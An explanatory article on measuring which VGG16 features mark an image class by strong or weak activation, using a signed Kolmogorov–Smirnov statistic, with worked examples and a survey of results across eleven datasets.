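# Measuring which CNN features characterise an image class, by their presence or their absence

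## CNN features and the question of what marks a class

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a neural network, used mainly for images, that passes a picture through a sequence of layers, each working from the output of the one before. Training adjusts the numbers inside the layers until the last layer gives the right label for most pictures in a training set. The network computes thousands of intermediate measurements of the picture, called features, before it produces a label. Some features come to respond to edges or patches of colour, and others to textures, faces or whole objects, without anyone specifying this in advance.

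Features in a trained network that respond strongly to pictures of a class are natural candidates for the features that mark it. Garcia-Gasulla, Parés and colleagues at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center argued in *On the Behavior of Convolutional Nets for Feature Extraction* (2017) that an unusually weak response can also mark a class. They scored every feature in the hidden layers of one well-known CNN against every class of eleven image datasets, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic with a sign that distinguishes strong responses from weak ones.

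### From a picture to one number per feature

A colour picture enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides small filters over this grid. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), works through an example with a 32 × 32 picture and a filter of 5 × 5 × 3 weights, which covers 25 pixels in all three colours. The layer multiplies each of the 75 weights by the pixel value under it, sums the products and adds a constant. This gives one number, which is large when the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The filter then moves over by one pixel and the layer repeats the calculation. The filter fits in 28 positions across the picture and 28 down, so it produces a 28 × 28 grid of numbers called an activation map.

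A layer has many filters, and each produces its own map, called a channel. The first layer in the lecture has six filters, so it has six channels. Each filter in the second layer spans all six and has 5 × 5 × 6 weights, which lets later layers respond to combinations of what earlier layers detected.

The sum at a given position can be negative. CNNs usually pass it through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, write as relu(x) = max(x, 0). Positive numbers stay the same and negative ones become zero, so sums of −0.1 and −30 can no longer be told apart. This loss is measurable in accuracy, which dipped slightly at the ReLU stages when Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, trained a classifier on the output of each successive stage of a network. Because no activation can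 fall below zero after ReLU, a feature can be unusually low on one class, and so mark it by absence, only if it is clearly above zero on a good share of the other images.

Zeiler and Fergus also examined what individual channels respond to, by taking each channel's nine strongest activations over a set of validation images and tracing them back to the pixels responsible. Channels in the second layer of their network responded to corners and to edges combined with colours, and channels in the third to textures such as mesh. The fourth layer had channels for dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth for whole objects such as keyboards. The top nine patches for one fifth-layer channel had little in common, but the traced pixels showed that it was responding to grass in the background. So a channel may be informative about a class without responding to the thing the class is named after. Because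 the method uses only the strongest activations, it doesn't show on which images a channel stays near zero.

A map has too many numbers for a simple comparison between classes. The usual remedy is spatial average pooling, which replaces each map with its mean over all positions, so that each channel contributes one number per image. In a companion paper, *An Out-of-the-box Full-network Embedding for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Garcia-Gasulla, Moreno and colleagues (2017) describe this number as the average degree to which the filter's pattern occurs across the whole image. They accept the loss of location because the description still includes every filter, and because location may matter little when the filters are used for a different problem from the one they were trained for.

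The mean also hides how a channel's response is spread across the image. In a 14 × 14 map, which has 196 positions, an activation of 19.6 at one position and zero everywhere else averages to 0.1, and so does an activation of 0.1 at every position. A small object that excites a channel strongly can therefore produce the same mean as a weak texture over the whole picture. A mean near zero is less ambiguous, at least after ReLU, because it indicates little response anywhere.

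The last layers of a CNN are usually fully connected. A unit in such a layer takes a weighted sum over the entire output of the previous layer, so it produces one number per image instead of a map. In what follows, a feature is either one channel of a convolutional layer, averaged over positions, or one unit of a fully connected layer. Its activation is the number it produces for an image.

### VGG16 and its 12,416 features

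The features in the Barcelona study come from VGG16, one of the networks that Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) presented in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. They trained it on 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes from ImageNet, and their Oxford team came second in the classification track of the 2014 ImageNet competition. Every convolutional filter is 3 × 3, a one-pixel border keeps each map the same size as its input, and all hidden layers use ReLU. At five points in the network, max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which halves the height and width of the maps.

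| Layers | Channels or units per layer | Map size for a 224 × 224 input | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 (2 layers) | 64 | 224 × 224 | 128 |
| conv2 (2 layers) | 128 | 112 × 112 | 256 |
| conv3 (3 layers) | 256 | 56 × 56 | 768 |
| conv4 (3 layers) | 512 | 28 × 28 | 1,536 |
| conv5 (3 layers) | 512 | 14 × 14 | 1,536 |
| fc6 | 4,096 | none | 4,096 |
| fc7 | 4,096 | none | 4,096 |

The thirteen convolutional layers supply 4,224 features and the two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7, supply 8,192, for a total of 12,416. (One sentence in the paper gives the number of convolutional layers in VGG16 as 16, but the paper's own table lists 13, and only 13 gives the right total. The figure of 16 includes all three fully connected layers.) The study leaves out the third fully connected layer, which holds the scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. About two thirds of the features come from fc6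 and fc7 and one per cent from the first two convolutional layers, so any figure for "all features" of VGG16 is weighted heavily towards the fully connected layers.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues ran ten crops of each image through the network (the four corners and the centre, plus their mirror images) and averaged the activations. This was already common practice, and it makes the description less sensitive to framing.

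They chose VGG16 because it is deep and its layers form a single sequence, with no branches or shortcuts. By current standards it is a historical test bed. Li and colleagues date the dominance of CNNs in computer vision to roughly 2012 to 2020, with transformers, a different architecture, taking over from 2021. According to PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, VGG16 has 138 million parameters and ranks the right ImageNet label first for 71.6% of images. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a later CNN, reaches 82.5% with 29 million parameters, and the best version of the large vision transformer ViT-H/14 reaches 88.6%. The method needs only one number per feature per image, which nearly any network can supply, but results from VGG16 alone cannot show whether the findings would be the same in other networks.

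### Source tasks, target tasks and the eleven datasets

The study takes a network trained on one dataset and examines which of its features mark the classes of other datasets. Researchers call this feature representation transfer. The source task is the one the network was trained on, here ImageNet classification, and the target task is the dataset whose classes are being examined. The target images pass through the network without changing its weights.

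Azizpour, Razavian and colleagues (2014), in *Factors of Transferability for a Generic ConvNet Representation*, ranked visual tasks by their distance from ImageNet classification and found that the best way to extract features, including the choice of layer, tended to vary with that distance. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues chose target datasets at various distances. Four are fine-grained, meaning that all their classes belong to one narrow family: bird species, flower species, dog breeds, and breeds of cats and dogs. Three contain general objects. The rest cover indoor scenes, food, textures, and knots in spruce wood graded by an industrial standard.

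| Dataset | Content | Classes | Images | Average per class | Overlap with ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| imagenet | general objects | 1,000 | 50,000 | 50 | full |
| cub200 | birds | 200 | 11,788 | 59 | partial |
| wood | wood knots | 7 | 438 | 63 | none |
| flowers102 | flowers | 102 | 8,189 | 80 | partial |
| caltech101 | general objects | 101 | 9,146 | 91 | full |
| mit67 | indoor scenes | 67 | 6,700 | 100 | none |
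| textures | textures | 47 | 5,640 | 120 | none |
| caltech256 | general objects | 256 | 30,607 | 120 | full |
| stanforddogs | dog breeds | 120 | 20,580 | 172 | full |
| catsdogs | cat and dog breeds | 37 | 7,349 | 199 | full |
| food101 | dishes | 101 | 25,250 | 250 | partial |

The imagenet row is the validation split of ImageNet, which has 50,000 photographs separate from the training images. It covers the case where the source and target classes are the same. The group trained nothing on the target datasets, so they could merge the training and test images. They kept only the test split of Food-101, however, because some of its training labels are wrong.

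The last column follows the group's own classification, which is a rough guide to distance from ImageNet. No ImageNet class is a kind of room, so mit67 counts as having no overlap. Yet Azizpour and colleagues put indoor scenes among the targets nearest to ImageNet, on the grounds that a scene can sometimes be recognised by several ImageNet objects occurring together. For example, features for beds and lamps can help a network recognise the class "bedroom".

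Averages also hide some very small classes. One class of wood knots has 14 images, while some Caltech classes have 800.

### Presence and absence

A low activation marks a class only if the feature is normally higher on other images in the dataset. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues explain this central idea with an imaginary dataset of two classes, whales and clownfish. A feature that responds to orange patterns is high on clownfish and low on whales, so it marks clownfish by its presence and whales by its absence. A feature that responds to wheels is near zero on both classes, so it carries no information about either.

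With two classes, a feature that marks one class by its absence also marks the other by its presence, so measuring absence becomes useful only with more classes. For example, a feature might be high on 66 of the 67 scene classes in mit67 and near zero on the remaining one. A search for presence would find almost nothing, because for any of the 66 classes, the feature is low in only about one in 66 of the other images. But its absence identifies the remaining class perfectly, since the feature is low in every image of that class and high in every other image in the dataset.

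For a feature f and a class c, the study separates the inner-class activations, which are f's values on the images of c, from the outer-class activations, which are its values on all the other images in the same dataset. In mit67, this gives 100 inner and 6,600 outer values for every class. The study labels each feature–class pair as characteristic by presence, characteristic by absence or uncharacteristic, depending on how the two sets of values differ. With 12,416 features and 67 classes, mit67 has 831,872 pairs, and the eleven datasets together have over 25 million.

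Because features are judged against the outer class, every result depends on the dataset. In the companion paper, the group observes that the features relevant to a bird among cars differ from those relevant to the same bird among other birds. A feature for feathers would help distinguish the bird from cars but would do little to distinguish it from other birds. A claim that a feature marks birds is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the birds are compared with.

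### Scoring features instead of layers

Earlier work on transferred features evaluated whole layers. *DeCAF* (Donahue, Jia and colleagues, 2013) compared several levels of a network as fixed descriptions of images for new tasks. Razavian and colleagues fed the 4,096 activations of one fully connected layer to a linear support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that sums the weighted features. This scored a mean average precision of 73.9 on the PASCAL VOC 2007 object benchmark, against 71.1 for the best earlier system in their comparison.

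The same procedure can rank layers by training a classifier on each layer's features and comparing accuracies. Zeiler and Fergus did this with an SVM on Caltech-101 and got 44.8% accuracy with first-layer features, 86.2% with the fifth layer and 85.5% with the seventh. On Caltech-256 the figures were 24.6%, 65.6% and 71.7%. Results like these made it standard to keep one late layer and discard the rest.

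Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues object that such a score is limited to classification and depends on the classifier, since some classifiers handle many variables or noise better than others. It is also a single number for thousands of features. We cannot tell from an accuracy of 44.8% which first-layer channels helped, with which classes, or whether they helped by being high or low. A linear SVM can give a feature a negative weight for a class, so that a low activation favours that class. Layer-level tests may therefore have been using the absence of features without this being visible in the results.

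Scoring features one at a time cannot detect informative combinations. A foliage feature would be high for both greenhouses and florists, and a glass-roof feature would be high for both greenhouses and shopping malls. Neither would single out greenhouses, though a classifier using both might do so easily. The group set this problem aside as one of feature selection and considered only what each feature conveys alone.

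## The signed Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, step by step

For each feature–class pair, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues compare inner-class and outer-class activations using one number between −1 and 1, D(f,c). It is a signed version of the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, developed from work by Andrey Kolmogorov and Nikolai Smirnov in the 1930s. Statisticians normally use the KS statistic to test whether two sets of numbers come from the same distribution. Here, D(f,c) measures how far apart the two sets of activations are, and in which direction.

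### Two cumulative curves and the largest gap

The calculation starts with two lists, the inner-class and the outer-class activations. For any threshold t, let F_in(t) be the share of inner-class activations at or below t, and let F_out(t) be the same share for the outer-class activations. F_in and F_out are the cumulative distributions of the two lists, and both rise from 0 to 1 as t increases.

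The gap between the curves at t is

G(t) = F_out(t) − F_in(t).

The ordinary KS statistic is the largest absolute value of this gap over all thresholds. D(f,c) is the signed gap at the threshold where that largest value occurs.

Suppose a feature responds to foliage, and a dataset has five pictures of greenhouses and ten of other rooms. The activations on the greenhouses are 0.6, 1.1, 1.4, 1.6 and 2.2. On the other rooms they are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.9. The gap can change only at these values, so they are the only thresholds to check. The table gives most of them.

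| Threshold t | F_in(t), greenhouses | F_out(t), other rooms | Gap G(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.7 |
| 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.5 |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The largest gap is at t = 1.0, where 90% of the other rooms but only 20% of the greenhouses are at or below the threshold. So D = +0.7, and the feature tends to be stronger on greenhouses. If the ten other rooms were the class instead, every gap would change sign and D would be −0.7.

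It is easy to get the sign backwards. The greenhouse activations are higher, but their cumulative curve is lower, because a smaller share of them falls at or below any given t. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues describe a positive D as inner-class behaviour being "above" outer-class behaviour, which is true of the activations but not of the curves. SciPy's *ks_2samp*, a widely used Python function for this test, bases its sign on the curves and returns +1 when the first sample's curve is higher at the largest gap. Anyone who enters the greenhouse activations first will therefore get −1 and has to flip it to match the study. In one example in the SciPy documentation, the first sample comes from a distribution shifted upwards by half a standard deviation, and the sign is −1.

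### Kullback–Leibler divergence and Bhattacharyya distance

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues considered two other measures of the difference between distributions. Both start from histograms. Let P(i) be the share of inner-class activations in bin i, and Q(i) the share of outer-class activations in the same bin. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

D_KL(P,Q) = Σ P(i) ln( P(i) / Q(i) ),

and the Bhattacharyya distance is

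D_B(P,Q) = −ln Σ √( P(i) Q(i) ).

Each is zero when the histograms are identical, and neither has an upper limit.

Their objection to KL is that it requires a fitted probability density, such as a normal curve. Different features might need different families of curves, and some might fit none. This objection is not very strong, since the formula also works on raw histogram shares, as the Bhattacharyya formula does. But with raw shares, if one image of the class lands in a bin that contains no other image, Q(i) is zero there and the divergence is infinite. This could easily happen with 50 or 100 images per class, depending on where the bins begin and end. The KS statistic works directly on the two lists and cannot exceed 1.

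They rejected the Bhattacharyya distance because it has no direction, and KL has the same defect. In the greenhouse example, suppose activations are split into two bins, "low" for values up to 1.0 and "high" for the rest. The greenhouses are 20% low and 80% high, and the other rooms are 90% low and 10% high. The KL divergence is about 1.36 and the Bhattacharyya distance about 0.35. If a second feature had low and high swapped, so that it was weak on most greenhouses and strong on most other rooms, both measures would stay the same, but D would change from +0.7 to −0.7. One could add a sign to either measure by checking which group has the higher mean, but the KS statistic gets its size and sign from the same threshold.

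The sign of the difference matters less when it is known in advance. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) used the unsigned KS statistic, among other measures, to see how well two groups of language-model activations separate along the line from one group's mean to the other's. The group the line points towards always has the higher mean. A CNN feature, however, may be high on one class of a dataset and low on the next, and the unsigned statistic would not distinguish the two cases.

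### D as the score of a one-threshold detector

The value of D also has a practical meaning. Consider a crude detector that flags an image as a greenhouse whenever the foliage feature exceeds t. Its hit rate, the share of greenhouses it flags, is 1 − F_in(t). Its false-alarm rate, the share of other images it flags, is 1 − F_out(t). Subtracting gives

hit rate − false-alarm rate = F_out(t) − F_in(t) = G(t).

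So a positive D is the largest difference between hit rate and false-alarm rate at any threshold. In the example, a detector with a threshold of 1.0 correctly flags four of the five greenhouses and wrongly flags one of the ten other rooms, so the difference is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. When D is negative, the detector instead flags an image if the feature is at or below t. Its hit rate is then F_in(t) and its false-alarm rate is F_out(t), so the largest difference is |D|.

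In medicine the difference is called the Youden index, after the statistician who proposed it in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. *ROC curves for spatial point patterns and presence-absence data* (Baddeley, Rubak and colleagues, 2025) defines a one-sided version that counts only positive gaps, and treats the rule "small values indicate the condition" as a separate, reversed case. On its own, the one-sided version would find only features that mark a class by their presence. D is the better score of the two rules, and its sign shows which rule produced it.

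*One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) also interprets the gap in terms of pairs. If we draw one greenhouse and one other room at random, the greenhouse is above the threshold of 1.0 and the other room is at or below it in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of pairs. The reverse is true in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of pairs, so the difference is again 70%.

Baranovski also points out that the index uses only shares within each group, so it does not depend on how common the class is. This makes D comparable between a dataset of 7 classes and one of 1,000. But D measures only how strongly the feature's behaviour changes on the class, so a high activation can be weak evidence for the class even when D is high. If a feature had the same 80% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate on a class of mit67, the detector would flag 80 of the 100 images in the class and 660 of the 6,600 others, so only about 11% of the flagged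 images would belong to the class.

D uses the threshold that gives the largest gap on the same images used to compute the score. Chance alone therefore produces some gap, and a larger one when the class has few images.

### Rescaling a feature

Multiplying all of a feature's activations by ten multiplies the best threshold by ten but leaves D unchanged. Any other strictly increasing change of scale, such as taking square roots, also leaves D unchanged, because D depends only on the order of the activations. Sewak and Hothorn (2022) build their whole method for medical tests on this invariance in *Transformation models for ROC analysis*. It is convenient for CNN features because one layer may produce much larger numbers than another, and D needs no correction for that. *Feature discriminativity estimation in CNNs for transfer learning*, a follow-up from the Barcelona group (Gimenez-Abalos,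 Vilalta and colleagues, 2019), first standardises each feature's activations by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This change is strictly increasing, so it doesn't affect the exact value of D.

The drawback is that D does not measure how far apart the activations are. If a feature's activation is higher on every greenhouse image than on any image of another room, D is 1 whether the margin is 0.01 or 100. If the activation is extremely high on 5% of a class's images and typical on the rest, that 5% can add at most 0.05 to the gap, even if no other image in the dataset comes close.

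In practice the invariance is only approximate. To save computation, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues divided the range of each distribution into 100 bins and looked for the largest gap at about 100 thresholds instead of at every observed activation. The saving is large, since for imagenet alone there are 12.4 million feature–class pairs, each with 50,000 activations. Checking fewer thresholds can lower the absolute value of D but never raise it. The loss should usually be small, but it depends on the shape of the distribution. With bins of equal width, a feature that reaches 50 on one odd image and stays below 0.5 on all the others would have nearly the whole dataset in its first bin, and the statistic would miss any difference between classes inside that bin.

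### Zeros after ReLU

ReLU can change D because it sets all negative sums to zero, so it is not a strictly increasing change of scale. Suppose a fully connected unit has a sum of −30 on every image of a class and −0.1 on every other image. Before ReLU, D is −1, because the unit is always lower on the class. After ReLU, all the activations are zero and D is 0. ReLU removes every threshold below zero from the search, so the absolute value of D for a fully connected unit can fall but never rise.

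The definition handles ties, since it counts all activations at or below t together. But many zeros limit how negative D can be. If a share z of the outer-class activations is zero, F_out(t) is at least z at every threshold from zero upwards. F_in(t) is never more than 1, so the gap cannot go below −(1 − z). For example, a feature that is zero on 90% of the images outside a class cannot get a D below −0.1 for that class, however consistently it is zero on the class itself. D can still be high, because its upper limit depends on the zeros within the class.

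This matters for VGG16, in which *Network Trimming* (2016), a paper on removing superfluous neurons, found 631 neurons whose output was zero more than 90% of the time. Zeros were most common in the higher convolutional layers and the fully connected layers. The features in the Barcelona study should be exactly zero less often, because they are averages. A channel's mean is zero only if the channel is zero at every position in all ten crops, and a fully connected unit's average is zero only if the unit is zero on all ten.

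### When the curves cross

In the greenhouse example the gap is never negative. Baranovski proves that this holds whenever the probability of belonging to the class never falls as the score rises. Real features may not meet this condition, and the gap can then be positive at some thresholds and negative at others. D records only the gap farthest from zero, so it leaves out the largest gap of the opposite sign.

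Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of florists, offices and greenhouses. The foliage feature is between 1 and 2 on every florist, below 1 on every office and above 2 on every greenhouse. Just below 1, the threshold has passed all the offices, which are half of the outer class, and no florists, so the gap is +0.5. At 2, it has passed all the florists but still only half of the outer class, so the gap is −0.5. The absolute value of D is therefore 0.5, but its sign is arbitrary because the two gaps are equally large. Yet a value between 1 and 2 identifies florists perfectly. *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020) likewise warns that "above the threshold" is not always the best rule for a diagnostic test.

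D is 1 or −1 only when one group lies entirely on one side of the other. The two distributions then do not intersect, as Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues say, but distributions that do not intersect can also have values of D between −1 and 1. The florists, for example, don't overlap with anything else and still score only 0.5. The KS statistic, which is the largest gap, equals one minus the area shared by the two density curves when the curves cross only once, and otherwise it can be smaller. Sewak and Hothorn equate the two quantities, but the florists' shared area is zero, so that formula would give 1 instead of 0.5.

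Kuiper's statistic, a close relative of the KS statistic, adds the largest positive gap to the size of the largest negative gap, and would give the florists a score of 1. But it doesn't show whether presence or absence marks a class, and for a class in the middle that question has no good answer. It is therefore safest to read D = +0.3 as "at the threshold that best separates the class from the rest, the class is higher". The looser reading, that the feature is generally higher on the class, is right only when the opposite gap is small.

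### What a given value means for normal distributions

It helps to translate D into a more familiar unit. Suppose a feature's outer-class activations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its inner-class activations follow the same distribution shifted up by d. Writing Φ for the cumulative distribution of the standard normal, the gap is

G(t) = Φ(t) − Φ(t − d).

The gap is largest where the two bell curves have the same height, which by symmetry is halfway between their means, at t = d/2. Since Φ(−d/2) = 1 − Φ(d/2), this gives

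D = Φ(d/2) − Φ(−d/2) = 2Φ(d/2) − 1.

| Shift d, in standard deviations | D |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.95 |

A downward shift gives the same values with a minus sign. For small shifts, D is about 0.4 times d, so a D of 0.15 corresponds to a shift of less than 0.4 standard deviations, and the two bell curves overlap almost entirely. D grows more slowly when the shift is large, and going from three standard deviations to four adds only 0.09.

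Activations after ReLU cannot be exactly normal, since none is negative. The formula also applies to some non-normal distributions, because D does not change under a strictly increasing change of scale. Sewak and Hothorn show that the formula holds whenever some such change would make both distributions normal with equal spread. It fails when the spreads differ, because the curves then cross. For example, if the class and the rest have the same mean but the class varies more, d is zero and D is not.

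### Why only a few classes can have a value near −1

A feature's D values across the classes of a dataset are not independent, because each class is the inner class once and part of the outer class in every other comparison. For example, a dataset might have ten classes of equal size and a feature that is either off (zero) or on (positive, with the same distribution in every class where it is on).

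Suppose the feature is off in one class and on in the other nine. For the class where it is off, F_in(0) = 1 and F_out(0) = 0, so D = −1. For each of the other nine, the outer class contains eight classes with the feature on and one with it off, so F_out(0) = 1/9, while F_in(0) = 0. The gap is about +0.11 at zero and only shrinks at higher thresholds, so D is about +0.11.

Now let it be off in four classes. For each of those four, the outer class includes the other three, so F_out(0) = 3/9 and D = 3/9 − 1, or about −0.67. The feature is just as silent on these classes as before, but silence is no longer unusual in the dataset. In general, with C classes of equal size and the feature off in k of them,

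D = −(C − k)/(C − 1) for each class where the feature is off, and D = +k/(C − 1) for each class where it is on.

| Classes with the feature off (of 10) | D for each "off" class | D for each "on" class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | +0.11 |
| 4 | −0.67 | +0.44 |
| 5 | −0.56 | +0.56 |
| 9 | −0.11 | +1.00 |

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues make this point in words: a feature can have extremely negative values for only a small set of classes, because a larger set would shrink the difference between inner and outer class. The restriction does not depend on features being simply on or off. Suppose m classes of equal size all have D at or below −x, and take the one whose largest gap comes at the highest threshold. At that threshold, at least a share x of the images in each of the other m − 1 classes is already at or below it. F_out is therefore at least (m − 1)x/(C − 1), and F_in must be higher than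 that by x without exceeding 1. It follows that

m ≤ 1 + (C − 1)(1 − x)/x.

No more than two classes out of ten, or 23 out of 200, can have a D of −0.9 or lower. The same argument applies to values near +1, so a feature's presence cannot be an excellent marker for many classes either.

One unit in fc7 of VGG19, a slightly deeper version of VGG16, provides an example of extreme negative values. The ImageNet pictures that activate it most show colourful flying animals on branches. In cub200, it has extremely negative values for four of the 200 bird species, all dull-coloured birds that live by water. If the unit were always on for the other 196 species and always off for these four, the formula would give −196/199, or about −0.98. Such values require a feature that most of the dataset shares, so the group expected them more often in fine-grained datasets than in collections of unrelated objects.

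## What the survey of eleven datasets found

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues started with the most extreme values of D, which are the easiest to interpret. For each feature involved, they collected the nine crops from ImageNet's validation photographs that activate it most, and compared these crops with the class that had the extreme value. The illustrations come from VGG19, but the group reports that VGG16 gave consistent results in every experiment.

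### Greenhouses, water birds and thistles

In mit67, the dataset of indoor scenes, the features with very high values for greenhouses respond to plants, grass or fields, whichever layer they come from. A feature that responds to food on plates characterises buffets, and one that responds to Gothic arches characterises cloisters. Florists have a high value for a channel in the third block of convolutional layers. The image crops that activate it most show colourful patterns that stand out from their surroundings, which fits a bunch of flowers but also many other things.

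Negative values need more interpretation. The fc7 unit with extremely negative values for four dull-coloured water birds responds most to colourful flying animals on branches. The group's visualisations showed that both the colourful figure in the centre and the cluttered background affect its activation. The low values could therefore reflect the birds' dull plumage or the open water behind them in place of foliage. D cannot separate these explanations, because it shows only that the unit is weak on pictures with a certain label. Pictures of dull birds in trees and bright birds on beaches would help to separate them, but showing what causes a low activation requires experiments that change the image.

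The flower dataset has a similar case with two fc7 units. One responds to orange and red patterns that radiate from a centre, and the other to wide petals. Both features are common among the 102 kinds of flower, and both units have some of their lowest values on classes that lack them. The spear thistle, which has a tuft of thin purple florets, has low values on both units. The two absences describe it roughly as a flower with neither a radial centre nor wide petals. This description is useful only among flowers, since a bus also lacks both features.

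The group chose these cases from the ten highest or lowest values of D in datasets with hundreds of thousands of feature–class pairs or more. The cases illustrate the extremes of D, but not what a typical pair looks like. Each feature's name is also only a person's summary of nine pictures on which the feature is strong.

There was an earlier example, in the narrower field of face recognition, of using missing activations, which Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues call novel. In *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust*, Sun, Wang and Tang (2014) studied the 512 neurons in a network's top hidden layer. For a given person, some neurons were consistently active and others were seldom active, even if the person was not in the training data. One neuron might be active for George Bush and seldom active for Colin Powell. Neurons of both kinds could individually distinguish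 the person from everyone else fairly accurately, but neurons with intermediate activity could not.

The face network suited this well because its neurons were active on 57% of the images on average, so D could be as low as −0.57. The Barcelona study extended the idea from faces to many kinds of image and from one layer to nearly the whole network.

### Absence depends on the other classes

In the imaginary dataset of whales and clownfish, the absence of the feature for orange patterns characterises whales, but the absence of the feature for wheels does not.

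Now suppose someone adds eight vehicle classes, each the same size as the first two. The wheel feature is on for all eight and off for whales and clownfish, so its D for whales falls from 0 to −8/9. The orange feature is on only for clownfish, so its D for whales rises from −1 to −1/9. The feature that marks whales by its absence has changed from orange patterns to wheels, even though the whale photographs and their activations are the same.

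In the enlarged dataset, most classes share a feature that a few lack. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues expected this pattern, and the extreme negative values that come with it, mainly in fine-grained datasets. Most birds in cub200, for instance, are colourful enough, or sit in enough foliage, to activate the fc7 unit. But the researchers support this expectation only with the bird and flower examples, and do not count the extreme negative values in each dataset, which would test it directly.

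### Convolutional layers

When the group plotted all the D values of a dataset together, the values formed two humps, one on each side of zero, with few in between. Each hump resembles a log-normal distribution with its longer tail pointing away from zero. The group concluded that most features help distinguish between classes in most datasets, at every depth of the network. Chance accounts for part of the gap around zero.

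Most of the values are modest. In their follow-up study, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues report a mean absolute D above 0.2 for every target task except food101. For normal distributions with equal spread, a D of 0.2 corresponds to a shift of half a standard deviation. The typical feature is therefore a much weaker marker of its class than the plant features are of greenhouses.

In the convolutional layers, the two humps are nearly symmetric. Positive and negative values are about equally common and equally large, so a search for presence alone would miss about half of the differences between classes. The distributions look much the same for all eleven datasets, even imagenet, whose classes the network learned during training. The group infers that these features are general descriptors that could be used for almost any image collection.

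The similar humps across datasets could also come partly from similar amounts of noise, at least in the early layers. Values there are larger in datasets with fewer images per class, and small classes produce larger gaps by chance. The relationship between class size and these values weakens with depth and disappears in the fully connected layers.

Two datasets depart from the pattern. In the first convolutional layers, wood and flowers102 have unusually large positive values, with no matching extension on the negative side. The group gives two reasons:

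- The classes differ in small, texture-like details, and early layers detect edges, gradients and blobs of colour. Some of the highest values in flowers102 belong to detectors of horizontal or vertical gradients in the first two layers.
- Some classes are very small, especially in wood.

These explanations are hard to separate because both datasets have fine details and small classes. Caltech101 also has a somewhat heavier tail than average, even though its classes do not differ mainly in texture. This suggests that class size matters by itself.

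The most discriminative features for the textures dataset are in the middle and upper convolutional layers, although this dataset might seem the most likely to favour early layers. Its textures extend over a whole image, while a filter in the first layers covers only a few pixels. Large parts of a picture labelled "wrinkled" contain no wrinkles. The dataset also has about twice as many images per class as the wood dataset.

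Studies that measure selectivity differently find much less of it in early layers. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) scored neurons by how few classes account for their strong activations. In a smaller relative of VGG16, it found no class selectivity in the shallow layers. About 5% of neurons in the third convolutional layer were fairly selective. In the fifth, more than half scored above 0.6, meaning that fewer than 40 classes activated them.

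Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found a similar gradient in ResNet-50, a later CNN with shortcut connections. Selectivity rose in every part of the network during the first epoch (one pass through the training data). It then fell within a few epochs everywhere except the last block of layers, where it stayed high.

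These results are compatible with the Barcelona survey. A detector of green might respond somewhat more strongly to greenhouses than to other rooms, and so have a D of +0.3 for them. It would also respond to hundreds of other classes, so it would score low on an index of how exclusively a feature responds to a few classes. D shows that early features carry some information about many classes, but not that they are specialised.

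### Fully connected layers and overlap with ImageNet

The fully connected layers behave differently from one dataset to another. In datasets far from ImageNet, the two humps are closer together and more values lie near zero. The group sorted the datasets by their overlap with ImageNet, with the following results.

| Overlap with ImageNet | Datasets | Values near zero | Balance of signs |
|---|---|---|---|
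| Full, broad content | imagenet, caltech101, caltech256 | almost none | more negative values, longer positive tail |
| Full, one family | stanforddogs, catsdogs | some | more negative values, longer positive tail |
| Partial | cub200, flowers102, food101 | some, most of all in food101 | more negative values, longer positive tail |
| None | mit67, textures, wood | some, but few in textures | nearly symmetric |

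Overlap with ImageNet does not by itself remove the values near zero. All the dog breeds in stanforddogs are ImageNet classes, yet some fully connected features are uninformative about every breed. The researchers suspect that these features respond to things outside the dataset's domain, such as non-living objects. Broad content also seems to matter, since textures shares no classes with ImageNet but has few values near zero. Its pictures show plants, animals and manufactured objects that many of the features can respond to.

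The two Caltech datasets differ greatly in size, but their distributions in the fully connected layers are almost identical, so content appears to matter more than size here.

The group attributes the unequal signs to how the network was trained. Fully connected features learned to respond strongly to a small set of classes and to stay low for the rest, which produces many negative values and a long positive tail. For example, if a feature is either on or off, and is on for 10 of 100 equally large classes, it has a D of +0.91 for each of those ten and −0.10 for each of the other ninety. If it is on for 50 of them, the values are about +0.5 and −0.5. The group proposes that in datasets without overlap, features respond moderately to many classes, which brings the distribution closer to the symmetric one.

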